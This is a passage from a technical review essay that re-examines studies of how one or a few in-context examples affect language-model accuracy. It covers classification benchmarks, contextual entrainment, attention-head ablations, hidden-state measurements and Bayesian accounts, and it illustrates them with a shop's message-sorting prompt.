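*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply a stated rule that contradicts what they know. The prompts from May 2026 describe a football shoot-out in which two teams take five shots each. Each prompt gives the rules for scoring and winning, then lists every shot as a hit or a miss. The model works out its answer in writing and names one team, the other, or both as the winner. Choosing correctly among these three labels requires counting.

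One version of the game uses the ordinary rules. The other six change them, for example by giving a point for every miss, awarding the win to the lowest score, offering prizes of ice cream or cars, or having players shoot the net at the ball. Albright and colleagues tested 14 models on 100 questions per version, both without examples and with three solved questions that followed the same rules. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% without the examples to 81.8% with them.

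The researchers tested the prompts with examples on only the harder half of the original questions, those that the fewest models had answered correctly. In the worst case, that half contained all of a model's errors, which would double its error rate even if the examples had no effect. The last column below gives the score each model would have had in that case. All figures are percentages averaged over the seven versions.

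| Model | No examples | Three examples | Worst case from harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 73.7 | 35.3 | 48.0 |
| Euryale 70B | 82.9 | 51.3 | 65.7 |
| Skyfall 36B | 91.9 | 69.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.1 | 81.0 | 98.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.1 | 74.3 | 80.3 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 97.9 | 84.6 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
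| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.7 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.9 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Nemotron Ultra 253B | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.3 | 98.7 | 96.6 |

(The paper prints one GPT-4.1-mini score as 0.78, but its averages only work with 0.99, so the table uses 0.99.)

Harder questions could explain all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's loss in accuracy, and Qwen 2.5 72B lost none. The other twelve models lost more than harder questions can explain, assuming all the models answered the same questions, as the selection method implies. The examples therefore probably reduced accuracy, but by less than the 12.8-point drop in the averages.

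The altered rules explain little of the drop in accuracy. With ordinary football rules, average accuracy still fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 points in the version that combined two changes. If the examples had mainly made models fall back on normal football, they should not have lowered accuracy under the ordinary rules. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models weren't used to the question-and-answer layout. Alternatively, the example answers may have given only the winner, which could have led models to skip the counting. The paper doesn't specify whether these answers included any working, or how often a wrong answer repeated one from the examples.

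Gemma 2, the smallest model of known size, lost the most. But Qwen 2.5 72B lost nothing, while the larger Hermes 3 405B lost 13 points. The study also included no models of around eight billion weights or fewer, the size the common explanation is about.

### Multiple choice and conversation: gains from format

In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, examples helped more often than they hurt. Models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, and were told to reply with only the label of the option they chose. The labels were letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals. With three examples, 15 of the 20 models had higher average accuracy across the three label styles, but the paper reports no statistically significant gain for any single style.

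Most of the large gains came from models that had not been following the required format. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a valid letter in 15% of its answers without examples and 79% with three, and its accuracy rose from 8.4% to 34.9%. The scoring counted only exact matches, so a correct choice with the wrong kind of label received no credit.

With ordinary numbers, the models already gave a valid label 99% of the time, so the examples had almost no format errors to fix. Adding the examples lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points. The same Llama model's accuracy fell from 39.4% to 25.8%. Nearly all its answers were still valid, so the examples made it choose the wrong option more often.

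With number labels, a model's family predicted the change in accuracy better than its size did, so these results don't support the claim about small models. Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters gained 5.4 and 9.7 points, while those with 7 to 72 billion changed by less than one point. Five of the six Llama models lost accuracy, including the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, and both models with 70 billion.

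*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), a study of conversation, also suggests that examples help most when a model doesn't yet produce the right kind of answer. The study used a prompt designed to make base models behave like assistants, with rules about helpfulness and honesty followed by three questions with friendly, well-organised answers. In a separate test, one randomly chosen example raised the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4-Turbo's from 2.9% to 12.0% for base Mistral 7B, and from 3.0% to 8.7% for base Llama 3.1 8B.

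The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B already answers like an assistant. GPT-4 rated its answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Added to the prompt | First answer | Follow-up answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.92 | 7.18 |
| Rules | 7.80 | 7.15 |
| Rules and one example | 7.54 | 6.82 |
| Rules and two examples | 7.70 | 6.84 |
| Rules and three examples | 7.58 | 6.48 |

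Adding one example to the rules lowered the first score by an average of 0.26 across the three possible examples. This loss is small, and the one-example scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. The loss on follow-up answers was larger with all three examples, possibly because none of the examples included a follow-up. These scores measure the quality of long answers from one small model, so they are only indirect evidence about classification.

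### How much the content of an example matters

Zhao and colleagues also tested altered versions of the three examples. With the correct answers, the first score was 7.58. It fell to 6.09 when they attached the answers to the wrong questions, and to 4.29 when they kept only the questions. Without the answers, the model sometimes answered every question in the prompt, including the examples, and GPT-4 gave these combined replies low ratings. The researchers report this behaviour only for examples without answers, so it doesn't explain the small loss from complete examples.

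Özyurt, Arkhmammadova and Yuret (2025), in *Locations of Characters in Narratives*, compared two kinds of correct example in a question-answering task. They showed models passages from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and asked where a character was. The instruction told the model to answer from the passage. Some prompts had examples from other Andersen tales, while others had artificial examples of one sentence, such as "Eric journeyed to the library." The researchers tested the examples on T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, and averaged its accuracy over 50 runs for each setting:

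| Examples | From other tales | One artificial sentence each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 1 | 18.7% | 31.3% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 51.9% |
| 6 | 13.4% | 59.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 59.5% |

The examples from the tales did far worse than the artificial ones, although they look more relevant. But the two kinds of example differed in length as well as content. T0++ can take in only 1,024 tokens, and the researchers gave each story example as much room as the query passage. One example therefore cut the passage to about 512 tokens, and eight cut it to about 114, which may have removed the sentence that gave the character's location. The artificial examples averaged 11 tokens and left the passage almost intact. To separate the effect of the examples' content from that of the shorter passage, the researchers would have to shorten the passage without adding an example.

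The loss from one artificial example is easier to interpret. Adding the example lowered accuracy by 16 points, and even the best of the 50 runs reached only 36.6%, well below the score without examples. The instruction was the same and the passage was barely shorter, so the example, or the layout it introduced, must have caused most of the loss.

In another test, Özyurt and colleagues added the sentence "John went into the kitchen" to the end of each passage. With a different wording of the prompt, this lowered T0++'s accuracy from 57.0% to 52.2%. So an irrelevant person and place can distract the model even outside an example, though a single artificial example lowered accuracy much more. Özyurt and colleagues don't report how often the model's wrong answers named the location from the example, so the role of copying is unclear.

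These results suggest that the shop should keep its example short, though they come from one older model with an unusually small limit on prompt length. They also give no reason to prefer an artificial message to a real one of the same length.

### Examples that follow the wrong rule

If an example and the instruction disagree, a model that relies heavily on examples should do worse than one that relies on the instruction. *Watch and Learn*, from October 2026, comes close to testing this with models that handle images. Its researchers trained a Qwen model with eight billion weights on image examples that follow an unstated rule. In a second version, they also hid some of the examples' labels during training, so that the model had to learn more from the images. They then tested the models with two correct examples, with no examples, and with two examples that followed a different rule from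 the query:

| Model | Correct examples | No examples | Examples of another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.5% | 32.2% | 14.0% |
| Trained on examples | 74.5% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Trained with some labels hidden | 77.8% | 30.2% | 6.4% |

*Watch and Learn* concludes that the model in the last row follows the examples' rule even when it is wrong for the query. But wrong examples also hurt the untrained model, which scored 18 points lower with them than with no examples. The drop was 15 points after ordinary training and 24 points after training with hidden labels, so only the second method made wrong examples more harmful by this measure.

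The prompts in this test contained only a general instruction to look at the examples and answer. They did not state the correct rule, so following the examples was a reasonable response. A test of whether an example can override a stated rule would need a prompt that states the correct rule and then shows an example that breaks it.

Training made the model rely more on examples, but the increase was smaller when the rules were stated than when they were hidden. Shuffling the answers in two-example prompts lowered the untrained model's score by 19 points, compared with 26 for the model trained with stated rules and 36 for the model trained with hidden rules.

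If text models learn the same way, the prompts in a model's instruction training could affect how it responds to the kettle example, as Micallef and Borg suggested for mT0 and BLOOMZ.

### Reasoning models and developers' advice

The best-known advice against examples is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where Guo, Yang and colleagues state that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" their reasoning model's performance. They recommend describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, without examples. They give no figures to support this advice, and they put three examples in the prompt when they tested the model on DROP, a reading test.

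The football results partly support them. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of the model, answered every question correctly without examples and scored between 88% and 98% with three, depending on the rules. Nemotron Ultra, the other reasoning model, lost three points on average. Since neither model had made any errors on the original questions, selecting the harder half can't easily explain the losses.

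Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, found the opposite in classification. The models they tested sorted about 550 Amazon reviews into five classes, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". The table gives accuracy by number of examples. The distilled models are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning.

| Model | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
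|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 91.3% | 82.6% |
| Distilled 70B | 60.3% | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 79.3% |
| Distilled 14B | 58.4% | 57.2% | 64.6% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Distilled 8B | 54.5% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 68.8% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.9% | 71.1% | 77.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |

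All seven models did better with 30 examples than with none, and R1 gained 14.5 points. This contradicts the statement that examples consistently make R1 worse. The results with five examples are less certain. R1's gain of 4.4 points has a p-value of about 0.08 in a test that does not account for the pairing of the reviews.

Among the distilled models, the two smallest lost accuracy with five examples and the two largest gained. The common explanation predicts this, but the 8B model's loss of 3.5 points is a difference of only 19 reviews, with a p-value of about 0.25 in the same kind of test. Huang and Wang also used only one set of examples for each number of examples tested, so a different selection might have reversed the small changes.

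The sentiment instruction may explain why examples helped R1 here but not in the football task. It lists the five classes but doesn't define the boundary between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive", so examples can show where to draw it, while the football rules leave nothing for examples to add. If so, the shop's prompt is more like the football task for clear refund requests and more like the sentiment task for messages that fall between two categories. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it or used exactly one example.

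Developers' advice also varies. Anthropic's guide for Claude users assumes examples can be worth including. The advice in *DeepSeek-R1* dates from January 2025 and concerns one model, so it is weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

Tests of reasoning models also need an output limit that leaves enough room for the answer. In Dan's benchmark, reasoning counted towards the limit. With a limit of 1,600 tokens, 36% of responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 46% from the smaller gpt-oss-20b ended before any visible answer. If an example makes a model reason for longer, a tight limit could turn correct answers into parse failures. A one-shot comparison should therefore count empty responses separately from wrong labels.

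## Measurements inside the models

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These records can show an example's influence even when the answer stays the same. Researchers can also change the numbers to test what causes an error.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates the list in a series of layers. In every layer, attention brings information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into that of the current token. Many parallel units, called heads, do this work, and each head has its own way of weighting the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into one score for each possible next token. These scores are the logits, and the difference between two of them sets the odds:

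$$\frac{P(\text{refund})}{P(\text{delivery})} = e^{\,\ell(\text{refund}) - \ell(\text{delivery})}.$$

If the kettle example raises the logit of "refund" by 4 and leaves the logit of "delivery" unchanged, the odds of "refund" against "delivery" rise about 55-fold. The answer changes from "delivery" to "refund" only if the logit of "delivery" was higher by less than 4 without the example.

### Words from the prompt become more likely

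Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a token becomes more probable as an answer simply because it has occurred in the prompt. They call this contextual entrainment. Their prompts begin with a short text and then ask a factual question, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. The text takes one of four forms:

- Related: a true statement of the same kind, for instance that bananas are white on the inside.
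- Irrelevant: a true statement of another kind, for instance that Canada's capital is Ottawa.
- Random: a single word drawn at random, such as "Promotion".
- Counterfactual: a false statement of the same kind, for instance that bananas are green on the inside.

These are the average effects of the first three on Llama 3.1 8B, where the "context word" is "white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion":

| Text before the question | Logit of context word | Logit of correct answer | Probability of context word | Probability of correct answer |
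|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.08 | +0.75 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | +4.92 | −1.23 | 0.01% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | +4.01 | −1.17 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The context word also gained in the other four models, GPT-2 XL and three more Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

The related statement, which is the most similar to a one-shot example, made the correct answer more likely in all five models. It can show what kind of answer is expected. Without context, Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russia's main language, its top answers included "Spanish".

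The context words were so improbable to begin with that even a 50-fold increase left them improbable. Labels in a classification prompt can be much closer in probability, so a smaller increase could change the answer. But the shop's instruction already names all four categories, so entrainment should make all of them more likely. The kettle example only adds another mention of "refund", and Niu and colleagues didn't measure how much a second mention matters.

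### Switching off attention heads

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached a gate to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. A closed gate sets the head's output to zero. They trained only the gates, rewarding settings that raised the correct answer's logit relative to the context word's and penalising settings that closed many gates.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. Switching them off moved the context word from about 38th to about 1,290th place among the possible next tokens. With no context in the prompt, the word ranked 1,757th. The correct capital ranked first throughout, so switching off the heads did not change the model's top answer.

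The same 36 heads contributed little to learning from an example. With one example of spelling correction in the prompt, the right word was among the model's top three in 73.6% of cases with the heads on and 72.0% with them off. For translation into French, the figures were 74.4% and 73.0%. Entrainment therefore seems at least partly separate from useful learning from examples, as Ali and colleagues' removal of copying neurons also suggests.

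Searches on other kinds of fact found different sets of 30 to 110 heads, and Niu and colleagues conclude that the heads are specific to each relation. The evidence for this is weak because repeated searches give inconsistent results. In five repeats for capital cities, any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, selected 80 heads for each of 19 relations and found a common core. A set selected using a mixture of relations shared 33 heads on average with a single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. It was also slightly more effective on average than the single-relation sets.

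Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured whether such heads cause wrong answers. They put one true sentence, such as "Paris is part of France", before a question like "Which country is Tokyo in?" and let the models answer freely. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.0% → 7.6% | 80.8% → 74.3% |
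| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% → 44.7% | 79.2% → 73.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% → 54.4% | 80.8% → 81.4% |

The base versions lost far more, but some of their errors may not be copies. A base model can continue a statement and a question with something other than an answer, and the scoring only checked for the right word.

Liu and Chu then switched off the 2% to 4% of heads that their searches had selected for at least half of the relations. This roughly halved the models' tendency to repeat the sentence but restored less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. On the questions used for this test, average accuracy was 77.5% without the sentence and 60.7% with it. Switching off the heads raised the second figure to 64.5%.

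### Entrainment and model size

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT base models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The logit gain for a random word was 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. For a false answer to the question itself, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the gain was smaller in the largest model (2.30) than in the smallest (9.69).

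Related true statements are again the best comparison for a one-shot example. In the smallest model, they raised the context word by 7.06 and the correct answer by only 1.35. In the largest, the gains were 3.90 and 3.34. The statements therefore favored the context word much more in the smallest model, which supports the claim that small models copy more, although the Cerebras models are old and the task was recalling facts.

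In newer models, the trend can be slight. Liu and Chu measured how much including a sentence in the prompt raises the average log-probability of that sentence's tokens. For opinion statements, the increase was 3.91 for Qwen3 0.6B and 3.35 for Qwen3 32B, a model more than 50 times as large.

### A correct answer that disappears

Entrainment experiments rarely use classification prompts, but Liu looked inside models that were classifying, in the experiment with eight examples all labelled "cat". Liu applied the output step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a rough reading of the answer at each layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, this reading favoured "dog" over "cat" for nearly every description of a dog in layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14. After balanced examples, it still favoured "dog" for 49% of them at layer 14.

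Liu concludes that the model first computes the right answer and then overrides it. But the queries in this measurement all described dogs, so middle layers that always favoured "dog" would have produced the same result. A second experiment, in Pythia 1B, is more convincing. Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those the model had computed for the same query after balanced examples. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% that balanced examples gave. The identical labels had evidently lowered this probability through attention in a few layers.

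### Twelve models and two Ukrainian tasks

In May 2026, Ovcharov measured how far examples move a model's hidden states overall, to test what he calls the distortion hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, examples harm a model by pushing its hidden states away from the right answer, so larger movements do more harm.

The study covers 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and two tasks with seven classes each. One is sorting 204 Ukrainian news texts by topic, and the other is predicting the outcome of 196 Ukrainian court cases, 28 per class. The prompts with examples contained several of them and were five to eight times as long as those without. In the court task, Ovcharov cut each example to 300 characters so that the prompts would fit the smaller models. Two models, DeepSeek R1 14B and Falcon Mamba 7B, gave no usable answers. The other ten had these accuracies, in percent:

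| Model | News, no examples | News, examples | Court cases, no examples | Court cases, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.9 | 54.4 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9 | 58.3 | 20.4 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 73.0 | 24.0 | 33.7 |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0 | 77.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Granite 8B | 33.3 | 56.9 | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 | 59.3 | 36.7 | 41.3 |
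| Qwen3 14B | 40.0 | 75.0 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8 | 72.5 | 38.8 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 | 55.9 | 35.7 | 34.7 |

Examples raised accuracy by 24 points on average for news and by 3.4 points for court cases. The small models gained most. Within the Qwen3 family, the gain on news shrank from 37 points at 8B to 35 at 14B and 15 at 32B. Mistral 7B's gain of 47.5 points is hard to interpret. Its score without examples was below the 14% that guessing would give, so something other than difficulty with the topics must have lowered that score.

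The study was meant to explain why examples harm some models, but it measured hardly any harm. Llama 3.3 70B lost 5 of 204 answers on news and 2 of 196 on court cases. Qwen3 14B lost one answer on court cases. None of these losses is statistically significant.

### The random-text control

Ovcharov compares the hidden state at the position where the model gives its answer, with and without examples. The shift is the cosine distance between the two states,

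$$\text{shift}_{\text{examples}} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{none}}, h_{\text{examples}}),$$

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A longer prompt can move the hidden state whatever it contains. Ovcharov therefore replaces the examples with random text of the same length, measures the shift again, and subtracts:

$$\text{content delta} = \text{shift}_{\text{examples}} - \text{shift}_{\text{random}}.$$

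The last column of the next table divides the random-text shift by the shift with examples. All the measurements come from the news task.

| Model | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Content delta | Length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% |
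| Nemotron 8B | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 0.116 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 20% |

The abstract puts the length share at 40% to 79%, but the paper's figures range from 11% to 79%, and only three of the 12 models exceed 40%. The text also states that the two models that lost accuracy had the lowest content deltas among the transformers with usable answers. That is true of Llama 3.3 70B but not of Qwen3 14B, which had a higher content delta than Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 32B, both of which gained accuracy on both tasks.

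The subtraction is questionable because two hidden states can be equally far from a third and still be far from each other, just as two towns can be 40 kilometres from a city in opposite directions. Taken at face value, Llama 3.3 70B's averages place its state about 47 degrees from the starting point with examples and about 42 degrees with random text, so the two states could be anywhere from 5 to 89 degrees apart. A low content delta therefore doesn't show that the examples' content had little effect. Measuring the distance between the state with examples and the state with random text would be more direct.

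Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in grammar and word frequencies as well as meaning, so the control may remove more than the effect of length.

### Does a larger change help?

Among the ten models with usable answers, those with a higher content delta tended to gain more from examples. The rank correlation was 0.65 for news (p = 0.043) and 0.59 for court cases (p = 0.074), where 1 means that the two orderings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. The share of attention on the examples did not predict the gain.

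Ovcharov contrasts the 0.65 with a correlation of 0.20 for the uncorrected shift and describes this as a reversal. But both numbers are positive, so even the uncorrected shift gave no support to the distortion hypothesis. The comparison also mixes two kinds of correlation. Recalculating both from the published table gives this:

| Correlation with the gain on news | Uncorrected shift | Content delta |
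|---|---|---|
| By rank (Spearman) | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| By value (Pearson) | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The random-text control makes a moderate difference when models are compared by rank and almost none when they are compared by value. The two rows differ mainly because of Granite 8B, which has a very high content delta and average gain. Ovcharov reports that leaving Granite out weakens the rank correlation to 0.50, but the table shows it rising to about 0.86.

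Content delta may mainly reflect how much a model had left to learn about the task. This simpler explanation fits the data at least as well. Models with low accuracy before they saw examples had the most room to improve, and they also had the highest content deltas. Zero-shot accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.75 with the gain and −0.83 with content delta. Controlling for zero-shot accuracy leaves a correlation of less than 0.1 between content delta and the gain. However, part of the −0.75 is built in, because the gain is the score with examples minus the zero-shot score, and ten models are too few to settle the matter.

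### Masking the examples in one model

Ovcharov also tried to show that the examples caused Llama 3.3 70B's drop in accuracy. He left them in the prompt but blocked the final token's attention to them in every layer. Accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% without examples.

The rise is seven answers, and Ovcharov reports no significance test. McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.016 if masking corrected seven answers and spoiled none, but 0.065 if it corrected nine and spoiled two. The model was compressed to four bits per weight, so the result may not hold for the original. The mask was also incomplete, because the words of the query could still attend to the examples and pass information to the final token.

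Even if the effect is real, it isn't evidence against the copying explanation, because blocking the examples would restore accuracy whether the model had been repeating their labels or had been misled by them in some other way. Ovcharov didn't count how often wrong answers matched a label from the examples.

The correlations also do not show whether copying occurs, because the shift measures how far a hidden state moves but not in which direction. Suppose "delivery" leads "refund" by 0.5 in logit for the message about the kettle lid. A small movement towards "refund" is enough to produce a copying error, while a large movement that keeps "delivery" ahead produces none. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that any large internal change is harmful, but it does not establish whether examples pull answers towards their own labels. Llama 3.3 70B's much larger loss with one example on AG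 News does not settle that question either.

### What one example can evoke

How much a model can learn from one example depends on what it already knows. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared two tasks in LLaMA-7B, an early base model, in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. When the model had to name a country's capital, one example raised accuracy from 0 to 70%, and further examples added little. The second task was to answer 1 for strings of more than five letters and 0 for shorter ones. Guessing would give 50% on this task, and accuracy passed 80% only with more than seven examples.

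The two tasks also looked different inside the model. Earlier researchers had found that the hidden state at the end of a prompt with examples can act as a "task vector". When they copied it into a run without useful examples, the model still performed the task. Zheng and colleagues confirmed this for capitals, but for string length, accuracy with the copied state was close to chance. Copying the hidden states at the answer of every example worked better. On strings containing only "a" and "b", it gave 66% accuracy, compared with 57% for the single task vector and 78% for real examples. The information about the new rule was spread over the individual labels, which is why the paper's later title includes the term "local task vectors".

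The slow progress on string length is partly due to the examples, because a pair such as "wkc → 0" shows neither the cut-off nor when to answer 1. The shop's kettle example is more like the capitals example, because the instruction defines the categories and the example only has to evoke a task the model can already do.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in prompts with three to ten examples, the task vector was close to a weighted sum of the individual examples' contributions, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured. When some examples fitted two rules and others only one, the relevant attention heads gave more attention to the unambiguous ones. A one-shot prompt has no second example for attention to shift to. If its only example is ambiguous, the instruction has to make up for it, but the prompts in these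 experiments contained no instruction, so the results don't show whether it can.

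## Theories that predict a loss after the first example

A model that reads one ambiguous example must combine it with expectations from its training and any instruction in the prompt. Several theories describe this process as Bayesian inference. The model starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each task the prompt might be setting. Each example then makes the tasks that fit it more probable and the others less probable. In these theories, a correct example can harm classification if its content suggests the wrong task.

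### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document has a hidden concept that governs which words follow which. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. For a finite list of concepts, its prediction is the average

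$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

However, a prompt with examples doesn't read like ordinary text. One line might end with Einstein's nationality and the next begin with Gandhi's name, a jump that biographies rarely make. Each example therefore adds evidence about the concept but also an unnatural transition that obscures it. Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples approaches infinity, predictions become as accurate as possible if the evidence in each example outweighs the error from the transitions. The proof doesn't establish how a single example affects accuracy.

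Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, but in one setting, where each word largely determined the next, accuracy fell below its zero-shot level with the first examples and recovered as more were added. They suspect that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt interfered with the network's predictions, but they did not test this.

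Larger transformers did better in these experiments. With 64 examples, accuracy was 60% for the transformer with four layers, 81% for the one with 12 and 85% for the one with 16, although the 12-layer and 16-layer models predicted ordinary documents equally well. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96% with slightly fewer weights than the smallest transformer, so the type of network mattered at least as much as its size.

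### GPT-3's loss on LAMBADA

Theorists who want to explain a loss after the first example often cite GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports an accuracy of 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

The fall from 76.2% to 72.5% does not isolate the effect of the example, because the prompt format changed too. GPT-3 continued the passage when it had no examples, but when it had examples it had to fill a blank at the end of the passage, which was followed by an arrow. Only the rise from 72.5% to 86.4% compares prompts in the same format. One-shot did worse than zero-shot at every model size, and the paper suggests this may be because models need several examples to recognise the pattern. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* gives a theoretical reason to expect such an effect: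 the prompt's template can change the output a lot when there are few examples, but it has less influence as more are added.

GPT-3 may also have seen some of the test passages during training. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports the GPT-3 developers' estimate that 57% of them appeared in the model's training data. Memorised text would probably raise the zero-shot score most, because in that setting the model just continues a passage, though the developers judged the overall effect negligible.

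GPT-3 showed a similar but much smaller dip on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a story or a set of instructions. Its accuracy was 78.9% with no examples, 78.1% with one and 79.3% with several. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, one example raised accuracy from 64.3% to 68.0%. The LAMBADA result is therefore weak evidence for a general theory that one example lowers accuracy.

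### A toy update

Suppose the shop's prompt could be setting one of two tasks. The right one is to sort messages by what the customer asks for. The wrong one is to sort them by the problem with the order, so that damaged goods always go under "refund". After the instruction, the model assigns the right task a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1.

Now the shop adds the kettle message, which is mostly about a late parcel and a cracked lid. Suppose a message like that is 20 times likelier to appear as an example of the wrong task. Both tasks give it the label "refund", so the label doesn't help to tell them apart. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the evidence:

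$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{9}{20}, \qquad P(\text{right task}) = \frac{9}{29} \approx 0.31.$$

The probability of the right task has fallen from 0.90 to 0.31, although the example is correct. Given the question about the replacement lid, the model will probably answer "refund" instead of "delivery". This counts as a copying error, although the model has applied a rule that differs from the shop's. The model would still label the login message "account", because nothing went wrong with an order. Comparing queries like the lid question with queries like the login message therefore can't distinguish this kind of mistake from copying by resemblance.

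A clearer instruction or a better example would prevent the error. With a clearer instruction that raised the prior odds to 99:1, the right task would still have a probability of 0.83 after the same example. If the shop instead used the lid question as its example, the label "delivery" would be evidence for the right task. Suppose that label is 100 times more likely under the right task and the content is still 20 times more likely under the wrong one. The odds would then rise from 9:1 to 45:1. An example on which the two rules disagree is therefore much safer than one on which they agree.

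The factor of 20 is invented, and measuring it for a real prompt would be difficult.

### Early ascent

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. They distinguish two ways examples change a prediction. In task retrieval, the examples change which familiar task the model infers from the prompt. In task learning, they change the model's estimate of the task itself, so it can learn a new task.

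In their theory a task is a noisy linear function, $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$, together with a typical input $\mu$. The training tasks form groups, and the tasks in group $m$ lie close to a centre $(\mu_m, w_m)$. The best possible predictor multiplies the query by a weighted average of slopes,

$$\hat{y} = x^\top \sum_m \tilde{\pi}_m \tilde{w}_m,$$

where $\tilde{\pi}_m$ is the updated probability of group $m$ and $\tilde{w}_m$ is the updated slope within that group. Retrieval changes the $\tilde{\pi}_m$, and learning changes the $\tilde{w}_m$.

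Their simplest case has one dimension and two equally common groups. Group 1 has inputs around +1 and a slope of −1, while group 2 has inputs around −1 and a slope of +1. The task in the prompt has inputs around +1 and a slope of +1, so it combines inputs like group 1's with the slope of group 2.

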